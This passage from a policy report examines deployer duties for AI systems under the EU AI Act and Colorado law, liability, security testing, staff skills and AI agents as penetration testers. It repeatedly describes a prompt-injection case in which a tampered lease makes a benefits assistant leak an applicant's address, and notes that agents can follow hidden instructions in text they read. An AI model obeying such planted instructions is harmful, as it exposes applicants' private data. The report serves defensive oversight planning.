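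These rules do not require a hospital to run penetration tests on a device it has bought. But a hospital that makes a device for its own patients must itself meet the regulation's general safety requirements. The security rules for AI in medical devices are still unsettled. The AI Act now lets the European Commission limit requirements such as those in Article 15 where product law already protects people equally well, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. A hospital that buys an AI scanner before then should put its security requirements in the contract.

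### Colorado's retreat from deployer duties

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in 2024. It would have required organisations that use high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management programme, and assess the system's impact every year. In May 2026, before any of these requirements took effect, the state replaced the law with SB 26-189, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

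The 2024 law did not require penetration tests either, but it gave companies a reason to do similar testing. The law firm Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that a company could defend itself against the state's attorney general if it followed a recognised risk framework and had found and fixed its violations through red teaming, user feedback or internal review. The new law drops this defence, but Jones Walker advises companies to keep their testing programmes.

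*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the duties that remain for deployers. They must tell people beforehand that they use automated technology in a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and the technology's part in it. That person can ask to correct inaccurate data and have the decision reviewed. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not simply defer to the system. This comes closer than anything in Article 26 to the stricter version of the benefits office's review objective, but the person has to ask for the review, and the deployer must provide it only as far as is commercially reasonable.

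Governor Jared Polis called the 2024 law a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the duties that the state has since removed as burdensome. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the state has removed important safety and testing requirements, and that people whose rights a company violates cannot sue under the new law. EPIC's objection matters most for hidden faults. A notice helps an applicant who already suspects a mistake, but the woman whose address went to a stranger received no adverse decision, so the new law gives her nothing to request. The old law would probably not have protected her either, because it was aimed at discrimination.

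The new law may also reach fewer people than its wording suggests. It covers decisions about public benefits, but Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that, according to the state's Department of Law, the act does not apply to state and local governments, so a city benefits office would be exempt. Enforcement is also uncertain, because a federal court has barred the attorney general from acting on violations that occur before the court rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI, or within 14 days after the ruling.

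### Claims by injured people

An injured person may be able to sue even if no regulator acts. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can take the product's cybersecurity into account when they decide whether it was defective.

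If the former partner uses the leaked address to find the woman and injures her, she could claim against the software company, and perhaps against the language model's developer as the maker of a defective component. A court could order them to disclose evidence. If technical complexity made it excessively difficult for her to prove that the assistant was defective or that the defect caused her injury, the court could presume whichever of these she had shown to be likely. The company could not reduce its liability on the grounds that an attacker had exploited the flaw.

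The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, or a privacy breach or discrimination on its own. A woman who misses two months' rent because of a wrong refusal therefore has no claim under it, although this is the harm the benefits assistant is most likely to cause. The directive also doesn't normally make the office liable, because a deployer is liable as a manufacturer only if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control.

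People harmed by the office itself have to rely on other laws. Under the GDPR, they can claim compensation for financial loss and distress caused by a breach of its rules. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a claim against Bulgaria's tax agency, after attackers published the data of millions of people. It held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation holding the data has to prove that it was adequate. It also held that people can be entitled to compensation for fear that their data will be misused. If the office wrongly refuses someone without breaching data protection law, that person depends on national rules about public authorities, which vary. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, including suing deployers, but has since withdrawn it.

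The office carries the burden of proof on security, so a thorough test report is useful evidence in its defence. The report can also be used against the office. If it described the lease attack in March and the office had done nothing by June, when the address leaked, the woman's lawyer would want it. Skipping tests to avoid this risk would be bad for applicants and legally unwise, because the office would have little to show a court.

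In the United States, Colorado's SB 26-189 sets rules for dividing fault between developers and deployers in lawsuits under the state's discrimination laws, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine says developers are generally not liable if a deployer used the system in a way they neither intended nor documented. The law voids contract terms that shift liability for a party's own discrimination to the other party. Deployers in Colorado need records of how they configured and used the system, which a good test would produce anyway.

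### Who should have to test

The AI Act gives most of the security work to the provider, and there is a good argument for this. The provider can read the code and the standing instructions, has the clearest right to authorise attacks on its own servers, and can fix what the testers find for every customer at once. If 40 cities use the same assistant and each pays three testers for two weeks, they buy 1,200 days of work, much of it spent finding the same faults. If the provider instead commissioned one 60-day test and each city spent three days checking its own settings, the total would be 180 days. Many small cities also couldn't judge whether a tester had done a good job, so a legal duty to commission tests might only lead them to buy the cheapest report.

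The first argument for the deployer is that the provider doesn't know which caseworkers can edit the rulebook, whether a former employee's login still works, or how carefully staff read documents when they are busy. It may not know that an administrator has opened the search tool to all files. It also has a commercial reason to set itself easy objectives. Hospitals could not tell from Epic's figures how its sepsis model would perform on their own patients, and a provider's security tests may be no better a guide to security in a particular office. The deployer also decides whether to let the assistant send letters at all.

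Much of this disagreement is about whether the harmful flaws are in suppliers' products or in customers' own setups. The best-known cases in this report, EchoLeak, McHire and Comet, all involved supplier flaws that customers could not have repaired. But researchers study products with many users, and a badly set permission in one city's office would rarely make the news, so the published cases can't show how common local flaws are. The two kinds of flaw can also combine. In the sample test, either the provider or the office could have restricted the search tool.

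It seems best to divide the duty to test according to who controls each part of the system. The provider would test the product before release and after each major change, and share the findings with its customers. The deployer would test its own permissions, documents and reviewers, in proportion to the harm its decisions could do. EN 304 223 already comes close to this division, though only as a voluntary standard, and DORA shows that a legal version is workable for firms with large budgets. For small public bodies, shared tests would probably have to be the norm. The 40 cities could hire one team to examine the assistant, then each use the same short list of local checks.

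A duty on deployers to test would achieve little without a right of access. If the provider could refuse to cooperate, the benefits office would pay for a test that covered its own logins but left out the search tool that exposed the woman's address.

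## The skills a deployer needs, and which it can buy

Access to the provider's systems would help the benefits office only if someone there could tell testers what to look for and understand the findings. The office has no security team, but its caseworkers, manager, few technicians and a lawyer at city hall already have, between them, some of the skills the work requires. The table lists those skills, each with a sign of competence that a manager without technical training could look for.

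| Skill | A sign that somebody has it | Can the office buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | She thinks of the landlord who tampers with a tenant's lease, as well as the dishonest applicant | Partly. An outsider can lead the work, but staff know who has a motive |
| Application and cloud security | He asks for every account that can reach applicants' files, including the supplier's old test accounts | Yes |
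| Testing AI systems | She checks that the hidden text reached the model before she concludes that the model resisted it | Yes |
| Statistics | He can say that no successes in 200 trials still allows a true rate of about 1.5% | Yes, but somebody at the office must understand the answer |
| Log analysis | She can start from one letter and find every document that influenced it | Yes, if the contract lets an outsider see the logs |
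| Incident handling | He copies the logs before anyone repairs the fault | The technical part. The office should speak to the people harmed itself |
| Contract writing | She can point to the clause that gives the office notice of a new model and time to test it | Yes |
| Knowledge of the people affected | He can explain why somebody with a good case might not appeal | Partly. Welfare advisers know a lot, but they don't see the office's files |
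| Authority to stop the system | She has switched the assistant off in a rehearsal without asking anyone | No, although a night service can act on a written rule |

Candidates can memorise the answer about 200 trials, so an interviewer should also ask what would change if all 200 had used the same lease. A good candidate will say that the result would then be weak evidence about other wordings.

One person can have several of these skills, even without a security job title. For example, a caseworker is doing security work when she notices that a doctor's letter is on the wrong form.

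### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 26(2) of the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's page, requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act sets no qualification or number of training hours, so the office has to work out what competence, training, authority and support a caseworker who reviews refusals needs.

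Competence should mean that the person reviewing a claim could decide it without the assistant and knows how the assistant tends to go wrong. Training should cover this particular system, including what a hidden instruction does and where the screen shows who supplied a document. Authority means she can overturn a recommendation. She has little real authority if she can agree with one click but must write a page of reasons to disagree. Support includes enough time and a senior colleague she can ask.

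In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Sharma reports that the dozen or so organisations he assessed often treated an organisational chart as proof of oversight. He would instead ask for a named reviewer, the decisions that person can make, what triggers an intervention, whom the reviewer calls next, and a record of what happened. When he asked at what point an organisation would suspend its system, people often went quiet. Sharma runs a consultancy, and his dozen or so clients are not a representative sample, but any deployer can check itself against his list in an afternoon.

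Article 26 does not apply yet, but caseworkers are already reviewing recommendations, so the office shouldn't wait for it.

### The weaker duty of AI literacy

Since February 2025, a separate duty in Article 4 has required providers and deployers of any kind of AI system to take measures to ensure, as best they can, that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and to recognise the harm it can cause.

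The 2026 amendment weakened this duty. Osborne Clarke's text shows that organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) concludes that the law no longer demands a specific outcome. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and put an extra burden on smaller firms in particular.

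Organisations still have a duty to act. According to OKdiario's *ChatGPT entra en el foco de la normativa europea*, national authorities have supervised this duty since August 2026 and can impose penalties under national law. The duty also covers contractors who operate AI on an organisation's behalf. No course or certificate is compulsory. Before the amendment, the National Law Review reported that the Commission advised organisations to record what they do and said they could put training requirements for outside staff into contracts.

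The training content can be quite basic. Linklaters' *EU guidance suggests firms may need to train clients and service providers*, which also predates the amendment, lists topics such as how AI works, whether the organisation is a provider or a deployer, and risks such as hallucination. A caseworker could learn all of that in an hour's talk and still be unable to recognise a tampered lease.

The amendment did not soften Article 26(2), so people who oversee high-risk systems will still need the necessary competence. The Act's preamble says that this includes "an adequate level of AI literacy" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*). The preamble isn't binding, but a regulator could use it to interpret the article. The office may therefore give most of its staff a short course, but it has to make sure that the caseworkers who review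 refusals are competent to do so.

Article 4 also requires organisations to consider the people they use the system on. Training at the benefits office should therefore explain why an applicant may need to keep her address secret, as well as how the software works.

### Whether training works

Neither article requires a deployer to check whether its training worked, and evidence on training against phishing (fraudulent emails that trick people into giving away passwords) is discouraging. In a trial published in 2025, researchers at the University of California, San Diego sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,000 employees of the university's health system over eight months. Trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained ones.

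Caseworkers might benefit more from training than the hospital employees did, because they spend minutes on a file rather than seconds on an email. The office can measure the benefit by adding invented applications with hostile documents to the ordinary queue before and after training. Suppose ten caseworkers each receive six such files both times, and together they catch 24 of the 60 before training and 36 after. The catch rate rises by 20 percentage points, but with so few files the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 37 points.

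If caseworkers catch no more after the course than before it, the office should change their screen rather than repeat the course. A screen that shows who supplied each document helps a tired caseworker who has forgotten her training.

### Skills frameworks and the shortage of specialists

Two public frameworks can help the office write a job advertisement or a tender. The NICE framework, from NIST, describes cybersecurity work in terms of tasks, knowledge and skills. Its AI security competency area covers protecting AI from attack, containing it, and dealing with threats from AI itself. The European Cybersecurity Skills Framework, which the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA published in 2022, describes 12 roles. Several match the office's needs, including penetration tester, incident responder, risk manager, and legal and compliance officer.

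None of ENISA's 12 roles is specific to AI, so a tester who fits the profile may never have attacked a language model. Both frameworks also describe security specialists, but the office's most important overseers are caseworkers. The frameworks are a good source of wording for the work the office buys, but the office has to describe the rest itself.

The office may struggle to hire a specialist. ISC2, a certification association, estimated in 2024 that the world was short of about 4.8 million security professionals, and about a third of the people it surveyed said their teams lacked AI skills. The estimate is based largely on how many staff respondents thought their organisations needed, not on how many jobs were open. ISC2 also sells training and certification, so it benefits if people believe there is a shortage.

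Even without a shortage, the office would have little reason to employ a penetration tester. Its test takes three people ten working days each, or 30 person-days in all, and retests might double that. A full-time tester would have nothing to test for most of the year and would gradually lose touch with new methods.

### AI agents as testers

Software might do some of this work, but the older research is of limited use to a deployer. *The Role of AI in Modern Penetration Testing* (Curtis and Eisty, 2025) reviews 58 studies, most of which used reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error) to find routes through computer networks. Only four used language models, and only five dealt with reporting and repair. The one notable working application in the review was a tool for space systems.

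Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested newer agents on a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked for at least ten hours' work. The AI agents, including ARTEMIS, which the researchers built, worked from the same kind of virtual machine. ARTEMIS uses one language model to plan the work and others to carry it out, and a separate step tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. It ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten hours.

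Each valid finding earned points for severity and for technical difficulty. The table shows selected results.

| Tester | Valid findings | Severity | Difficulty | Total | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 of 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 | – |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 of 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 | $18 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 | – |
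| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 of 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 | – |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and cost about as much per hour as a professional. The paper's summary compares $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh, and almost half of its submissions were invalid.

The scoring deliberately rewarded difficult attacks, whereas ordinary penetration tests favour flaws that are easy to exploit. A deployer should care more about the easy flaws, because a criminal will try simple attacks first, such as guessing the password "123456". ARTEMIS would still have come second if the scoring had counted only severity.

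People and agents missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web page, which the ARTEMIS agent missed because it worked by typing commands and had trouble with graphical screens. It also reported a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page. But it broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers would not open its page.

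The safeguards were stricter than in several of the AI tests that reached outside organisations in 2026. A researcher watched every agent throughout and could stop it by ending the program, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. One of the university's IT staff also watched the network. The rules allowed testing only on listed parts of the network and excluded suppliers' systems. Lin and colleagues saw no agent leave the permitted area, and the university fixed the flaws before publication.

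The ranking is tentative, partly because ten hours is much less than the one or two weeks of a normal test. The IT staff knew about the study and let through actions they would otherwise have blocked. Ten people and a few runs of each agent are too few for a reliable comparison. The models also date from 2025, so current agents may well do better.

More importantly for the benefits office, the study did not test attacks on an AI system. The flaws in the study were default passwords, outdated software and files open to anyone. Finding them doesn't require knowing that a lease can contain instructions for the AI system, or that a refusal with a plausible reason may be wrong. So the study provides no evidence that an agent could find the lease attack or judge its effect on the woman whose address leaks.

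An agent could still check the office's ordinary software often, between tests by people. Somebody would have to confirm each finding, and the agent should work on the copy with invented applicants. On the live system, it might send real applicants' files to the firm that runs its model. It would also read whatever attackers had written there, and could follow instructions hidden in that text.

### How to judge an outside tester

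In the same study, the ten professionals together found 49 different flaws, but none of them found more than 13. Most of them found the same two flaws, while most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. A report from one competent tester may therefore leave out most of the flaws. The office should ask for different people in the next test, even if it uses the same firm.

Lin and colleagues also noticed that the weaker professionals relied on automated tools without checking the results, while the best combined scanning with careful manual work. The office can ask a candidate to show an anonymised finding from an earlier job and explain how they confirmed it. A candidate who can only point to a tool's output is probably offering just an automated scan.

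Article 31 of the AI Act is a possible model for the rest of the contract. It sets requirements for notified bodies, the organisations that officially assess some high-risk systems. They must be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and may not offer consultancy that would compromise their judgement. They also need procedures to protect confidential information, and liability insurance. Article 31 does not bind penetration testers, but the office can ask them to meet the same requirements. Independence matters because, for example, a firm that sells filters against prompt injection has a commercial reason to concentrate on attacks that its filter would stop.

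Article 31 also requires notified bodies to have enough in-house competence to evaluate work that others do for them. The benefits office needs the same competence to judge whether a test report is good. At least one employee should be able to read a finding, ask why the testers think the attack caused the harm, and repeat one of the attacks on the copy.

The office can also check a testing team's skill by leaving a known flaw in the copy, such as a search tool that opens every file, without telling the team. A team that misses the flaw has not tested the privacy objective properly. The office should use the result only to rule firms out, because a team that finds the flaw may still be weak elsewhere.

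### What the deployer has to keep

An outside firm can attack the assistant, read its logs and draft a contract, but the office keeps the legal duties of a deployer. Sharma describes deployers who assumed their vendor's documentation would also cover their own processes. He points out that a vendor's certificates and audit evidence cannot replace the deployer's own record of what happened in its offices.

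The office also has to decide for itself how much harm to applicants it will accept, such as how many wrong refusals, because a supplier would bear none of the loss and could not be voted out by the applicants. Staff could let someone else switch the assistant off, for instance a security firm that watches it at night, but they would have to write the rule first, such as "stop all letters if one contains an address that is not on the applicant's file".

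### A staffing plan for the benefits office

The office needs one person responsible for the assistant, who investigates alarms, deals with the provider and can stop the system. It also needs a deputy who can replace her. The hours below follow from the workloads estimated earlier, except those for the owner and the analyst, which are guesses.

| Task | Who does it | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the system | A manager with experience of casework | 20 |
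| Deciding 30 refusals again | Experienced caseworkers | 15 |
| Checking alarms from the detector | Caseworkers | 6 |
| Weekly figures and logs | An analyst, whom several cities could share | 8 |
| Calls to welfare advisers and refused applicants | A caseworker | 2 |
| Total | | 51 |

The checks take about one and a third full-time jobs. If the assistant saves half an hour on each of 300 applications a day, it saves 750 hours a week, and the checks use about 7% of that. A city that says it can't afford them has probably already budgeted the whole saving for other things.

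The office would buy the two-week test, the retests, legal help with the contract, and a firm to call in an emergency. If it cannot find 51 hours, it should reduce what the assistant may do. An assistant without the letter tool needs less watching, although staff would still have to check its recommendations.

### A staffing plan for a bank

Suppose a bank uses one model to score loan applications and another to read payslips. It already employs security testers, as well as statisticians who check whether its credit models predict defaults correctly, but they may work in different departments. The statisticians usually test with past data that nobody has tampered with, while the security testers look for ways an attacker could move money. Both groups may therefore fail to test whether an altered payslip could mislead the models.

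The bank could form a team of two security testers, a statistician and someone from the complaints department who knows what happens to people after a wrong refusal. If the four worked together for 20 days each quarter, they would spend 320 working days a year between them, or about one and a half full-time jobs. The bank would still hire outsiders for the tests that financial regulators require and to check its own team's work. It shouldn't hire the consultancy that helped build the scoring model.

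The person who can stop the model should not report to the head of lending, because the lending department loses business every hour the model is off. The bank also can't rely on financial rules to meet the competence requirement for the people who oversee the system, because the exception for banks in Article 26 covers only monitoring.

### A staffing plan for a small clinic

Suppose a clinic with ten staff receives 60 messages from patients each day and buys an AI tool that sorts them into urgent and routine. The clinic has no security staff and couldn't judge a detailed test report. A doctor should be responsible for the tool, with a nurse as deputy. The contractor who looks after the clinic's computers can check the accounts and permissions. For tests of the tool itself, the clinic should team up with other clinics that use it, or ask a nearby hospital to read the provider's test report.

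Unlike the benefits office, the clinic can easily manage without its AI. Reading all 60 messages at two minutes each takes two hours, so the doctor can switch the tool off as soon as she suspects a problem. If the benefits office switched its tool off, its backlog would grow by 200 applications a day.

The main danger is that the tool marks an urgent message as routine, either by mistake or because another patient has found wording that pushes his own messages to the top. If the tool marks 45 messages as routine, a nurse can read them all the same day in an hour and a half. A patient with chest pain might then wait hours for a reply, which is still dangerous, but he would not wait until the next week. The tool would save little reading time, but staff would see most of the urgent messages sooner. If the clinic can't spare a nurse for that hour and a half, the tool alone determines who waits,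 and the clinic should not use it.
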